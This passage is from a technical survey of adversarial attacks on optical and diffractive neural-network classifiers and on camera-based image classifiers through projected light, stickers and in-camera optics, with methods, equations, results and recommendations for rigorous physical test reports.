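$$g = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar e} = \frac12\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} + i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\right).$$

Mathematicians call this a Wirtinger derivative. It points in the complex-plane direction that raises the loss fastest. A small change $\Delta$ in the field raises the loss by about $2\,\mathrm{Re}(g^*\Delta)$. Software packages differ in whether they include a factor of ½, which doesn't affect a ranking by gradient alone but matters when the attacker adds the squared term.

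An attacker who can set brightness and phase freely can move each pixel in its best direction. Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Perturbing the Phase*, define a complex FGSM that does this. It replaces the sign of the gradient $g$ with $g/|g|$, a complex number of length 1, and limits the distance each value moves in the complex plane to $\varepsilon$. They also define a phase attack, which keeps the size of each value $e$ and turns its phase by at most $2\arcsin(\varepsilon/2|e|)$. For a pixel of size 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 6 degrees.

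Eilers and colleagues tested the attacks on networks that classify radar and MRI data, which are naturally complex-valued. With several steps, the phase attack did more damage than the attack that could change both size and phase. On the radar data, it reduced the networks' scores to zero at every limit of 0.01 or more, which the freer attack never did at any strength tested. Every change the phase attack can make is also available to the freer attack, so the freer attack must have missed adversarial examples it could have found. Tests of complex-valued classifiers should therefore include the restricted attacks.

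### Brightness and phase encoding

A binary display allows only one change per pixel, so the attacker has to work out what that change does to the field. If a flip changes the field at the display by $\Delta$, the reading changes by

$$2\,\mathrm{Re}(z^*u\Delta) + |u|^2|\Delta|^2.$$

| Encoding | Field when off | Field when on | Size of $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ideal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
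| Brightness, liquid crystal with some leakage | 0.0316 | −1 | 1.03 |
| Phase, quarter of a cycle | 1 | $i$ | 1.41 |
| Phase, half a cycle | 1 | −1 | 2 |

For the same starting field, a half-cycle phase flip produces twice the interference term and four times the squared term of a flip under ideal brightness encoding. The gradient therefore predicts the effect of flips less accurately on a phase display.

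The encodings also differ in what an attacker can do with the background. In a brightness-coded image of a white digit, the background is dark, so an attacker who may change only the background can add light but not remove it. In a phase-coded image, background pixels are as bright as the digit, and flipping one reverses its existing contribution at the detectors without changing the total light. Limiting the attacker to the background is therefore probably less restrictive on a phase display, although nobody appears to have measured the difference.

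*Inverse-designed nanophotonic neural network accelerators for ultra-compact optical computing* (2025) tested a fabricated chip with phase deviations in its inputs. It attributes the chip's tolerance to an encoding in which brightness carries most of the information. The test did not include an attack on the phase.

### The first attacks, in simulation

In *Late Breaking Results* (2021), Li and Yu made the earliest attack on a diffractive classifier, a simulated three-layer network with 95.4% accuracy on MNIST. They enlarged the digits to 200 by 200 pixels and used grey levels rather than binary ones. Their complex-valued FGSM takes the sign of the gradient and applies the real part to the image's amplitude, the imaginary part to its phase, or both. All three versions reduced accuracy to about 20% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

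Phase was the least effective target at small budgets, the opposite of what Eilers and colleagues found. Li and Yu argue that this is because every original image had the same phase everywhere, so phase carried no information about the digit. Their model also seems to add the phase change to the field as an imaginary part. Taken literally, this would add light to blank pixels, but the transparent film they suggest for a real phase attack could not add light.

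Larger budgets made the attacks weaker:

| $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy under phase attack | Under amplitude attack | Under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 50.4% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 50.4% | 63.0% |
| 4 | 58.1% | 50.4% | 63.7% |

At $\varepsilon = 1$ or more, clipping the amplitude to between 0 and 1 leaves only those two values. The amplitude attack is then the same as the crude binary attack that makes every flip expected to increase the loss according to the gradient, and the classifier still gets half the digits right.

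Li and Yu attribute the result to clipping, but clipping alone cannot explain it. If the margin were linear in the pixels and the gradient pointed downhill, a longer step would move some pixels further in a useful direction and leave the others at their limits, so it could never do worse than a shorter one. The gradient must have stopped being valid along the way, as we would expect from the flip formula.

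The attack on an interferometer mesh in *Adversarial attacks on an optical neural network* (Jiao, Song and Xiang, 2022) is simpler because the classifier is linear. A block of 16 interferometers multiplies four inputs by a 4 by 4 matrix, and the system reuses the block 490 times to score a 784-pixel image for ten classes. The classifier's accuracy was 91.3% on MNIST and 83.5% on Fashion-MNIST.

The attack lowers the score of the correct class $k$, raises that of another class $l$, and penalises the squared change in the image with a weight $\gamma$. (The printed objective has the two classes the wrong way round for this purpose.) With both scores weighted equally, as in the paper, the best change to pixel $m$ is

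$$\delta_m = \frac{w_{lm} - w_{km}}{2\gamma},$$

where $w$ are the classifier's weights.

Jiao and colleagues attacked 200 correctly classified images from each data set. When they targeted the runner-up class with $\gamma = 2$, they fooled the classifier on 84% of digits and 88% of clothing images. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn with $\gamma = 1$, which allows changes twice as large, and succeeded on 61.87% of attempts for digits and 50% for clothing.

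These rates depend heavily on the choice of $\gamma$. The formula for $\delta_m$ does not depend on the image, so the attack adds the same pattern to every image with the same pair of classes. This lowers the margin between the two classes by a fixed amount, $\lVert w_k - w_l\rVert^2/2\gamma$, so the attack fails on images that start with a larger margin. A smaller $\gamma$ would fool the classifier on more images but make the changes more visible. The published update also has no step to keep pixel values from going negative, although light intensities can't be negative.

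The paper describes no measurements on a chip, so its results are best read as simulations. It did not test binary inputs either.

### A binary attack on liquid-crystal hardware

*Physics-aware Complex-valued Adversarial Machine Learning in Reconfigurable Diffractive All-optical Neural Network*, by Ruiyang Chen, Yingjie Li and colleagues (2022), comes closest to a full test of a binary, background-only attack on optics. Light from a 532-nanometre green laser passes through four liquid-crystal SLMs spaced about 28 centimetres apart. The first displays the image, the next three are the trained layers, and a camera records how much light lands on each class's region. The flip formula applies because the signal stays optical until it reaches the camera.

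Software enlarges each MNIST digit or Fashion-MNIST clothing image to 100 by 100 pixels and thresholds it at 0.5. Dark pixels still transmit about a thousandth of the light. This corresponds to an amplitude of 0.0316, so about 32 dark pixels whose light arrives in phase contribute as much to the field as one bright pixel. A digital model that assumes dark pixels transmit no light would leave out this contribution.

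The gradient is only as accurate as the phases in the model. In the three-pixel example, turning on pixel 3 darkens the detector because its light arrives half a cycle out of step. If the model's phase for that pixel is wrong by more than about 73 degrees, the model incorrectly predicts whether the flip darkens or brightens the detector. For green light, that is a path error of only 107 nanometres.

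Ruiyang Chen and colleagues ran into this problem while training the classifier. Their first model used a standard fast method for calculating diffraction, which treats each pixel as a single uniform source. The trained layers focused a digit 1 to a clear spot in simulation but produced a random-looking pattern on the real device. The SLM's pixels are 36 micrometres wide, almost 70 times the wavelength, so light from different parts of a pixel arrives out of phase. An attack computed with this model would probably have failed on the device. A second model that integrates over each pixel's area matched the camera images. They also had to add an 80-pixel border around each trained layer to catch light spreading from the edges, and to align the SLMs to within a few pixels.

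The attack computes one gradient, takes its real part, and flips every permitted pixel where that real part is positive. A mask protects all pixels that were bright in the original, so the attack can only add bright pixels to the background. The number of flips is unlimited. If a digit covers an eighth of the image and the real part is positive at half of the background pixels, the attack turns on about 4,400 of the 10,000 pixels.

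Whether a positive sign is the right test depends on the encoding. The paper models a bright pixel as $-1$ and a dark one as 0.0316, so turning a pixel on moves the field in the negative direction. A positive real part of the gradient would then mean that turning the pixel on lowers the loss, to first order. The rule is correct if the gradient is taken with respect to the display's grey level, as another passage describes it. It is also correct if bright pixels have a phase of zero, as in *Bridging Light with Deep Learning* (Li, 2025), a dissertation by one of the paper's two lead authors. Anyone reimplementing the attack can check the sign by flipping a few pixels in simulation and seeing whether the loss rises or falls.

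**Simulated results.** Each classifier distinguishes only three classes, so guessing would give about 33%. The last row of digits comes from Li.

| Classes | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 1, 2, 7 | 98% | 44% |
| Digits 0, 1, 2 | 98% | 63% |
| Digits 0, 3, 7 | 98% | 81% |
| Digits 0, 5, 9 | 97% | 77% |
| Digits 1, 5, 8 | 95% | 41% |
| Digits 3, 4, 5 | 93% | 49% |
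| Digits 6, 7, 9 | 95% | 60% |
| Trousers, pullovers, sneakers | 97% | 72% |

With the digits 1, 2 and 7, the attack caused the classifier to label most 1s and 7s as 2s, while 2s were still classified correctly. Accuracy fell to 44%, not far above the roughly one third that a classifier would score by answering "2" to every image. The result could therefore reflect a general tendency to classify any digit on a cluttered background as a 2. The published results do not compare the attack with random flips under the same mask.

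The higher figures are weak evidence of robustness. The attack computes a single gradient and makes every flip it indicates, an approach that worked poorly at large step sizes in Li and Yu's simulations. A greedy attack that computed the exact effect of each flip would very likely do better on the digits 0, 3 and 7, with far fewer flips. Both accounts describe the altered digits as readable, but neither includes a test of whether people could still read them.

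The journal version, *Physics‐Aware Machine Learning and Adversarial Attack*, mentions "experimental verification" of the attacks in its abstract. The team's bulk measurements were of accuracy on unaltered digits, which was 95% both in simulation and on the device for a three-digit classifier. Li describes the accuracies under attack as emulation results, while the team showed individual examples of attacks on the device.

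The optical classifier misread both a 1 and a 7 as 2, as the simulation predicted. The clothing result is less clear. The 2022 paper shows a sneaker and reports that the attack reduced the share of light in the correct region, but that in experiments this region might still receive the most light. The paper attributes this to the detail lost in thresholding and the weak light from the altered images. Li's account shows a pair of trousers misread as a pullover in both simulation and experiment. A few examples are enough to show that such an attack can work on real optics, but too few to estimate a success rate.

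**Comparison with digital networks.** Ruiyang Chen and colleagues also attacked a small fully connected network and a small convolutional one, using 260 by 260 images of the same three digits. The attack pushed the fully connected network's answers towards 2 and the convolutional network's towards 1, while the optical network showed a different pattern of errors. They conclude that diffractive networks behave differently under attack. The comparison shows which mistakes each network makes, but it can't rank them by robustness because the attacks had no common flip budget.

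**Thin margins.** Li also measured how easily the predictions of simulated diffractive networks could change. For each correctly classified image, Li converted the detector readings to probabilities, subtracted a small amount from the highest, and divided it equally among the other nine classes. These are the MNIST results with eight phase levels per pixel.

| Trained layers | Accuracy | After moving 1% | After moving 3% | After moving 5% |
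|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 39.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 96.1% | 87.6% | 66.1% |
| 5 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.7% |

The one-layer network is nearly as accurate as the five-layer one, but its classifications depend on much smaller differences between readings. This may make it easier to attack, but the test doesn't establish this, because the conversion to probabilities depends on the overall brightness, and the number of flips needed to change a classification depends on how far each flip moves the readings.

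### Binary images on optical hardware since 2024

No experiment published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have attacked binarised images written to a DMD or SLM and reported the accuracy measured on the device. Attacks restricted to background pixels also appear untested in this way. The evidence on such attacks is therefore limited mainly to the 2022 simulations and the few images measured with them.

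One suitable device is the DMD classifier in *Robust class-gated single-pixel diffractive optical neural network with random-aberration-aware training*, which shows ten composite patterns in turn for each handwritten digit. If each pattern combines the digit with a different class's mask, flipping one input pixel would affect all ten readings, and the flip formula would apply to each reading with its own weights. The team did not attack the classifier.

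*Ensemble nonlinear optical learner by electrically tunable linear scattering* (2025) displayed all 512 possible binary images of 3 by 3 pixels on a DMD and recorded the resulting light patterns. This comes close to an exhaustive test, although it was not intended as one. The recordings include all 2,304 pairs of images that differ by a single flip, so the minimum-flip distances of a classifier trained on them could be looked up directly. The study used the data to break down the system's response into Boolean terms, each depending on a particular combination of pixels. The same breakdown could check the flip formula, because if light meets the pattern only once, the readings contain terms for single pixels and pairs but none for three or more.

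Other recent work uses similar equipment for a different target or studies a different threat. *Laser-based holography for projecting adversarial perturbations to attack image classifiers* uses a DMD and a laser to project the perturbation, but the laser light is the attacker's tool, not part of the classifier. *The Unlikely Hero* (2024) studies attackers who flip bits in an optical network's stored weights.

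*Restricted Modulation Freedom Enhances Noise Robustness in Coherent Diffractive Optical Networks* (2026) adds random noise to the inputs. A seven-layer MNIST network with restricted modulation kept 81.21% accuracy, while a less restricted seven-layer network kept 48.39%.

*PrometheusFree* (2024) simulates an attacker who uses a laser to heat one spot on an optical chip, which shifts the phase of the light there. Accuracy averaged 93.8% with a fault at a random spot but was 2.5% with a fault at the worst spot, so deliberate damage in optics can be much more harmful than random damage.

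## Producing the computed pattern with real light and hardware

When the target is an ordinary digital network behind a camera, the attacker has to produce the perturbation with ink, projected light or a change to the camera's optics, and the perturbation can lose much of its effect before it reaches the network.

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) measured how much weaker adversarial patches become when they are printed. These patches are small patterns that cover part of an object. The tests used five objects and two object detectors, whose average confidence was 0.97 without a patch and 0.66 when software pasted the patch into the photograph. Printing the same patches as stickers, on an industrial printer that costs about \$35,000, lowered confidence only to 0.90, less than a quarter of the drop the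 digital patches caused.

Biton and colleagues blame inaccurate colours and camera noise. They found that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches, but this count includes even the smallest change in brightness. Two photographs of the same still scene, taken 30 seconds apart, differed at about 78% of pixels. The size of the changes in their later experiments is a more useful clue. The largest change at any pixel averaged 233 brightness levels for digital patches and only 49 for stickers.

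Printing does not always reduce success rates this much. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches still had high success rates after being printed and photographed. The patches in the first comparison were made with a standard software library's default settings, which do not model the printer.

### What the hardware changes

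| Limit | Effect on the pattern | How the attacker can allow for it |
|---|---|---|
| A projector adds light but cannot remove it | No pixel can become darker than it is in room light | Start from uniform grey light and clip to the projector's range |
| Lenses blur fine detail | Single-pixel changes fade | Include blur in the model, or change blocks of pixels together |
| Brightness responses are non-linear | Some steps shrink and others grow | Measure the response curve and invert it |
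| Surfaces and inks alter colours | The camera records the wrong colour | Calibrate each pixel, or use only colours already measured |
| Alignment, viewpoint and noise vary | The pattern differs from shot to shot | Average the loss over random conditions |

A forward model predicts the photograph from the pattern. Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, use one for a projector and camera. If $r$ stands for the share of light that the surface reflects towards the camera, their model simplifies to

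$$I = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\big(r\,[k * (G\,x^{\gamma_p})] + a\big)^{1/\gamma_c},\ 0,\ 1\Big).$$

The projector receives the pattern $x$ and has power $G$ and response exponent $\gamma_p$. Convolution with $k$ models the blur, $a$ is the room light, and $\gamma_c$ describes the camera's response. The attacker can backpropagate from the classifier's loss through these steps to the projector pattern.

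A pattern's brightness changes can be much smaller in the photograph than in the projector input. For example, with no blur, $G = 1$, $r = 0.3$, $a = 0.2$ and both exponents equal to 2.2, an attacker who raises a projector pixel by 0.05, from 0.50 to 0.55, raises the photograph's brightness by only 0.014, from 0.547 to 0.561.

### Averaging over conditions and leaving a margin

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with conditions that the attacker cannot fix in advance. The attacker draws $K$ random conditions $T_k$, such as shifts, rotations and changes in brightness, and maximises the average loss:

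$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f(T_k(x+\delta)),\, y\big).$$

An attacker who flips binary pixels can average each pixel's flip score in the same way. Suppose the pattern may land correctly or one pixel to either side, with equal probability. One flip lowers the margin by 0.9 when the pattern lands correctly but raises it by 0.3 in each of the other positions, so it lowers the margin by 0.1 on average. Another flip lowers the margin by 0.4 in all three positions. Without averaging, the attacker would choose the first flip, even though the second lowers the margin by 0.4 on average rather than 0.1.

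Han and colleagues tested averaging over viewpoints by optimising projector patterns for between 1 and 18 camera positions, then photographing three real scenes from 20 new positions. Going from 1 position to 18 raised the success rate from 50.7% to 90.9% for untargeted attacks and from 10.2% to 51.5% for targeted ones. Part of the gain may come from stronger patterns, since the 18-position patterns changed the photographs by about a fifth more.

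The untargeted rates may also be too high, because they count every answer that differs from a classifier's most common answer under plain grey light, even at new positions where the classifier would have given a different answer without the attack. Targeted rates are less affected. The method also needs a stationary object and works poorly on dark surfaces and complicated shapes such as leafy plants.

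A pattern that barely works in simulation is likely to fail in reality. In *CAPAA*'s example, a teddy bear meant to be classified as a "rooster" may be classified as a "hen" instead. *CAPAA* therefore continues the attack until the simulated confidence in the target class reaches 0.9. If real conditions add a normally distributed error to the margin, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a pattern with a simulated margin of 0 works half the time, while margins of $-1$ and $-2$ raise the success rate to 84% and 98%.

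### OPAD step by step

OPAD, the projector attack of Gnanasambandam and colleagues, replaces trial and error with calibration. Its model at each pixel is

$$g = V\,\mathcal{M}(f) + b,$$

where $f$ holds the red, green and blue values sent to the projector and $g$ the values that the camera records. $\mathcal{M}$ is the projector's response curve, the 3 by 3 matrix $V$ describes how the surface and camera mix colours, and $b$ is the contribution of room light. The attack works as follows:

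1. Photograph the object under six patterns: uniform grey at level 85 out of 255, the same grey with red, green or blue raised to 140, uniform grey at 140, and a pattern that runs repeatedly through all 256 levels.
2. Subtract the first photograph from each of the three coloured ones. The differences show how colours mix at every pixel.
3. Undo the mixing and compute the ratio $n = \dfrac{\mathcal{M}(f)-\mathcal{M}(85)}{\mathcal{M}(140)-\mathcal{M}(85)}$ for each colour. Reflectance and room light cancel out, so every pixel has the same curve and the 256-level pattern reveals it in one photograph.
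4. Invert the curve to find which projector value produces a given colour in the photograph.
5. Starting from the object under uniform grey light, take one step of an ordinary attack such as PGD on the photograph.
6. Convert the result to projector values, clip them to the available range and convert them back to a predicted photograph. Return to step 5, for 20 rounds in all.

In the main test, all pixels in each 8 by 8 block shared the same gradient so that blur would not erase the pattern.

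For one colour with $\mathcal{M}(f) = f^2$, $V = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, grey light at $f = 0.6$ gives a reading of 0.38. If the attack needs a reading of 0.48, the projector value must rise to 0.75. If it needs 0.15, the projector would have to remove room light, so clipping sets $f$ to 0 and the reading stops at 0.20. The pixel's full range is 0.20 to 0.70. On a dark surface with $V = 0.05$, the range would be only 0.20 to 0.25.

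An attacker can also use these ranges to find which bits the projector can flip when software thresholds the photograph. With a threshold of 0.5, the projector can flip the pixel on the lighter surface but not the one on the dark surface. Calibration therefore yields a mask of flippable pixels, which the attacker can combine with a background mask. Gnanasambandam and colleagues did not test binarised photographs.

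The same analysis explains why some objects are hard to attack. The camera already records a bright red shirt at nearly the maximum red value, and the way a shiny apple reflects light leaves the attacker little control. OPAD succeeded in 31 of 64 targeted attacks: all 16 on a cardigan, 8 of 16 on a basketball, 4 of 16 on a mug and 3 of 16 on a teddy bear. Gnanasambandam and colleagues attribute these differences to the objects' surfaces, but that is probably only part of the reason, because they list fabric among the easier materials and teddy bears are usually made of fabric.

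Better evidence that calibration matters comes from attacks on a book with 15 target classes, which compared OPAD's pixel-by-pixel calibration with a single colour correction for the whole image. OPAD succeeded on 10 targets and the simpler correction on 3, all of which OPAD also reached. If the two methods were equally good, the seven targets on which they differed would all favour the same method only about 1.6% of the time.

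An OPAD pattern computed for a camera sensitivity of ISO 800 worked on a metal stop sign from ISO 200 to ISO 1600 but failed at ISO 3200, where many pixels reached maximum brightness. The patterns were visible, and Gnanasambandam and colleagues conclude that this kind of attack cannot be made unnoticeable.

### Limiting the search to patterns the device can make

Another approach is to search only among marks that can be physically produced. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put a nearly transparent sticker on a camera lens. Because the lens is focused far beyond the sticker, a printed dot appears as a faint blurry spot, and the sticker cannot produce sharp pixel-level patterns.

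The researchers first printed 50 dots, photographed a scene with and without each one, and fitted a model of the spots' size, opacity and softness. They then fixed those properties and allowed up to ten dots in ten printable colours. For each dot in turn, the attack tried every combination of colour and candidate position, kept the best, then adjusted the positions using gradients. This resembles a greedy search over pixel flips, with a dot in place of a pixel. On real video, the stickers made the classifier choose the target class about half the time.

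**A portable projector.** Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, projected patterns onto faces so that face recognition software would identify them as somebody else. Their small projector had a lower resolution than its input signal, and its light produced moiré, a pattern of false stripes, in phone photographs. Precise calibration was impossible, so they changed the attack in several ways:

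- A penalty kept pixel values similar within each 8 by 8 patch.
- The attack worked in grey and stayed within the part of the projector's range where its response was roughly linear. It shifted the ends of that range at random to allow for measurement error.
- Each step added simulated moiré and random changes in brightness.
- One pattern had to work on five photographs taken from slightly different positions.

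Face recognition networks score how similar two faces are, with 1 as a perfect match. In tests on five people and five artificial heads or masks, similarity to the target face was on average 14% lower with the real projection than in the digital attack. Nearly all the physical attacks still passed the networks' thresholds for a match.

The loss was larger than average on the network that the attacker used. For the grey patterns, similarity fell by about 22% on that network and by about 10% on the other two. A likely reason is that the pattern's finest details are tailored to that network and are also the first to disappear in projection.

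The patch penalty and colour adjustments account for only part of the good result. On one plastic head, the loss was 19% with the basic attack, 17% with the patch penalty and 14% with the colour adjustments. Each physical score was the best of three photographs, so the success rate for a single photograph could be lower.

A laser can produce a binary perturbation. *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks* (2023) uses short pulses to brighten groups of rows in a camera that reads its sensor row by row. Each bit in a list sets whether one pulse is on or off. If a sensor has 1,000 rows and each pulse affects ten, the attacker chooses only about 100 bits, and flipping one changes a whole stripe of the photograph.

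*Laser-based holography for projecting adversarial perturbations to attack image classifiers* (2025), which uses a micromirror device, aims at smaller spots. Its first method ranks pixels by their effect on the classifier and accounts for the laser's wavelength, because a green laser, for example, mainly changes the green channel.

The second method turns the chosen spots into a hologram, a pattern on the device that forms the desired image after the light has travelled. It uses the Gerchberg–Saxton algorithm, which alternates between calculating the light at the device and at the image. At each step it keeps the computed phase and replaces the brightness with the required values.

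On/off mirrors produce a hologram made only of zeros and ones, whose Fourier transform is equally bright at opposite points. Each intended spot therefore has an unwanted twin, so the method includes a filter to suppress these twins. The abstract reports successful attacks under varying conditions but gives no success rate, so it supports little beyond the attack's feasibility.

### Changing the light inside the camera

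An attacker who controls part of the camera can avoid the object's surface altogether. *Light Lies* places an SLM where the lenses separate the image into its spatial frequencies, from coarse shapes to fine detail. The SLM delays each frequency by a phase $\varphi$. If $X_0$ is the image before this stage, the camera records

$$X = \big|\mathcal{F}(e^{i\varphi})\big|^2 * X_0,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform over the lens opening. The attack therefore spreads light in the same way everywhere in the image and cannot change a chosen pixel on its own.

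The attack minimises the weighted change to the photograph minus the classifier's loss. The weight starts high and is cut tenfold each time the attack fails. In simulations with 1,000 images, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 33.4% for ResNet50 and from 84.0% to 26.0% for VGG16. Random phase patterns that distorted the images by a similar amount left accuracy at 89.4% and 82.8%, so the choice of pattern caused nearly all of the drop.

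In the physical experiment, both networks misclassified all ten real objects, which they had classified correctly without the attack. Under common lens faults set to a similar level of distortion, ResNet50 classified all ten objects correctly and VGG16 classified nine correctly. But by a second measure of distortion, the lens faults changed ResNet50's photographs about a quarter less than the attack did. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. The ten objects may also have been unusually easy to attack, since the attack fooled the networks on all of them in simulation too.

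*Black box phase-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers* (2025) extends this attack to cases where the attacker can see only the network's output scores. The attacker changes the phase in simple shapes and measures the effect of each. The average success rate ranged from 32% to 63%, depending on the shapes' size, number and strength. The paper also validates the method on a physical set-up.

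Phan, Mannan and Heide, in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, attacked one particular camera through its image processor, the chip that turns raw sensor data into a finished picture. The chip's workings are secret and it has no usable gradient, so they trained a neural network to imitate it.

The imitation's output closely matched the real processor's, but in one example the classifier gave the target label for the imitation's picture and still recognised the real processor's picture correctly. The researchers then trained the imitation further on attacked images, which made its gradients more useful. The final attack alternated between a step that pushed the classifier towards the wrong class on the chosen camera's images and a step that kept its answers for the other cameras unchanged.

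The attack succeeded on 92% of images against one commercial processor, but the same perturbations fooled the classifier on at most 4.3% with any of the other three. The attack added these perturbations directly to the raw data, so the result does not show that they would still work if produced physically.

The lens experiment is a more realistic test because Phan and colleagues displayed the altered images on a monitor and photographed them. Attacks designed for one lens succeeded 90% of the time through that lens but fooled the classifier only 4.5% of the time through another. The researchers allowed changes of up to 20/255, instead of the usual 8/255, because the camera would weaken them.

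A camera can also strengthen a perturbation. Against a network trained to resist attacks, patterns limited to 16/255 on the monitor succeeded up to 58.2% of the time, compared with a published 26.6% for digital attacks. Image processing had enlarged the changes, so the network's input exceeded the 16/255 limit set on the displayed pattern.

### Searching with the real device

If the hardware is too hard to model, the attacker can measure each candidate pattern on the real device. In an early example, *Projecting Trouble* (Nichols and Jasper, 2018) did this with a single projected square on a 32 by 32 grid and found some objects easier to attack than others. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that an earlier attack designed in computer graphics did worse in reality because reflectance, room light and camera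 noise were hard to simulate, which is a reason to return to measuring on the device.

Biton and colleagues repeatedly projected a patch, photographed it and updated it. This reduced one detector's confidence to 0 for a stop sign and 0.16 for a toy car, compared with 1.00 and 0.96 for printed patches.

The comparison overstates the benefit of searching on the device. Across the experiments, the projections changed the photographs about four times as much as the stickers did. The baseline was an object with no projection, so some of the effect could come from bright light alone.

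The attack also depended on distance and worked best near the limit of the detector's range. The median fall in confidence for the toy car was 0.65% at half a metre and 76.53% at a metre and a half. Any further away, the detector missed the car even without a patch.

### What a test report should record

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises physical tests for showing isolated successes, and proposes trials with life-sized cut-outs and a digital screen in a laboratory with controlled lighting. *AdvScene* adds that averaging over conditions improves an attack but does not replace a proper evaluation, and tests one fixed patch under controlled changes in a reconstructed scene. A report on a physical trial should include at least the following:

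- **The intended and the measured pattern.** Keep the file sent to the device and a photograph of what it produced. For a binarised input, threshold the photograph and count how many intended flips occurred and how many other bits changed.
- **The simulated result for the same pattern.** Without it, nobody can tell a weak attack from a good attack that the hardware spoiled.
- **Repeated trials.** Report every trial, not the best one, and realign the equipment between some of them. Fifty photographs taken without moving anything test camera noise but not alignment.
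- **An unperturbed control.** Photograph the same object from the same positions without the pattern. For a projector, use uniform light of the same average brightness.
- **A random pattern of equal strength.** Use the same mask and number of flips, and check that the measured change is also similar, because blur may weaken scattered dots more than clusters.
- **The conditions.** Give the distance, angle, lighting, exposure, lens and image processor, since a pattern that works with one camera may fail with another.

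Suppose a classifier is wrong on 3 of 50 photographs under uniform light, 9 of 50 with random patterns of the same strength as the attack, and 36 of 50 with the attack. The error rate is 72% under attack and 18% with random patterns, so the attacker's choice of pattern adds 54 percentage points.

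## Testing the claim that a physical classifier is robust

Several groups report that classifiers built from physical hardware resist adversarial examples better than digital ones. Most of their evidence is failed attacks, and an attack on a device can fail for at least four reasons.

| Explanation | Why the attack fails | Test that removes the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in each run | Noise hides the effect of a small change | Average scores or gradients over many runs |
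| Hidden parameters | The attacker cannot compute gradients through part of the classifier | Give the attacker the parameters, or careful measurements of them |
| Mismatch between the device and its digital model | The attack aims at a decision boundary that lies elsewhere on the device | Run the attack's search on the device itself |
| A distant decision boundary | No permitted change is large enough | None, so the attack should keep failing |

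Only a distant boundary protects a classifier against a well-informed attacker. The other three are sources of gradient masking, and noise also disrupts attacks that use only scores. Suppose a flip lowers the margin by 0.2 and the device adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every reading. An attacker who compares one reading from before the flip with one from after gets the direction of the effect right only 56% of the time. Averaging 100 readings before and 100 after raises this to 92%, so the noise slows the attack without moving the boundary.

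Gradient masking is often visible in the results. One warning sign, as with thermometer encoding, is a white-box attack that does worse than a transfer attack. Another is accuracy that rises with the attacker's budget, as it did in Li and Yu's simulations. Digital arithmetic can also cause masking. The voting-bubble classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* often reached a confidence of exactly 1, and rounding then produced gradients of zero. On one network, a version of PGD did not become steadily stronger as its budget grew. A modified loss overcame the problem. A tester should therefore check the digital parts of a hybrid system before attributing its robustness to the optics.

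The absence of these signs is weaker evidence than their presence. *Fluently Lying* (2026) found that white-box attacks worked on a spiking object detector while transfer attacks had almost no effect, and treats this as evidence against gradient masking. But a transfer attack can also fail because the substitute model is too unlike the target. The detector's performance fell steadily as gradient attacks grew stronger, which is better evidence that its gradients were useful.

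### An optical processor with unknown parameters

The best-known defence based on hidden parameters comes from Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*. It uses an optical processor from LightOn, the French company where most of the team worked. Light carries a binary pattern $x$ through a scattering medium, and a camera records

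$$m = |Ux|^2,$$

where $U$ is a large matrix of random complex numbers fixed by the medium. Even the designers don't know its entries.

The team placed the processor inside VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Digital layers extract features from a colour photograph, software turns 512 of those features into bits, the optics mix the bits into 8,000 readings, and a digital layer chooses the class. The attacker can still change the photograph's pixels in small steps, because the binary step comes later.

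Training such a network is awkward because backpropagation would need $U$ to carry the error back past the optics. The team used direct feedback alignment instead. It takes the error $e$ at the network's output, multiplies it by a fixed random matrix $B$, and uses the result to train the layer just before the optics:

$$\Delta W \propto -\big[(Be)\odot f'(a)\big]\,h^{\top}.$$

Here $W$ are the layer's weights, $h$ is its input, $a$ is its weighted sum and $f'$ is the slope of its activation function. Backpropagation carries this signal to the earlier layers and trains the layers after the optics as usual. The method works because the weights gradually adapt until the random signal points in a roughly useful direction.

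**White-box attacks.** On the real processor, accuracy under PGD was 20 to 40 points higher than for an ordinary VGG-16. The attacker replaced the missing gradient with either the training signal $Be$ or BPDA, which used a smooth curve in place of the binarisation and a new random matrix in place of $U$. BPDA did no better, as expected, because a gradient passed through an unrelated random matrix has, on average, no correlation with the true one. The experiment shows that these attackers lacked a good gradient, but it gives little evidence about how far away the decision boundary was.

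The black-box tests used a simulated processor and allowed 15,000 queries per image. The strongest attack, a combinatorial search over blocks of pixels, fooled the ordinary network on every image, but fooled the defended network on only 70% of CIFAR-10 images and 76% of CIFAR-100 images. Hiding the parameters cannot explain this difference, because the attack never uses them. When Cappelli and colleagues tested the components separately, binarisation alone lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points and the random mixing alone by almost nothing. Together they lowered it by about 40.

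Part of that gain may also be due to masking. The scores don't change until a feature crosses its threshold, so a search that relies on small improvements in the score often finds none. Results from a gradient-free attack can therefore still overstate robustness.

**Transfer attacks.** Against adversarial examples made with an ordinary VGG-16, the defended network was 15 to 45 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, and 3 to 10 points on CIFAR-100. The whole gain came from the training method, and a network with that training but no optics did better than one with both. Making the examples with a network trained by feedback alignment would have been a harder test.

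### ROPUST and the recovery of the matrix

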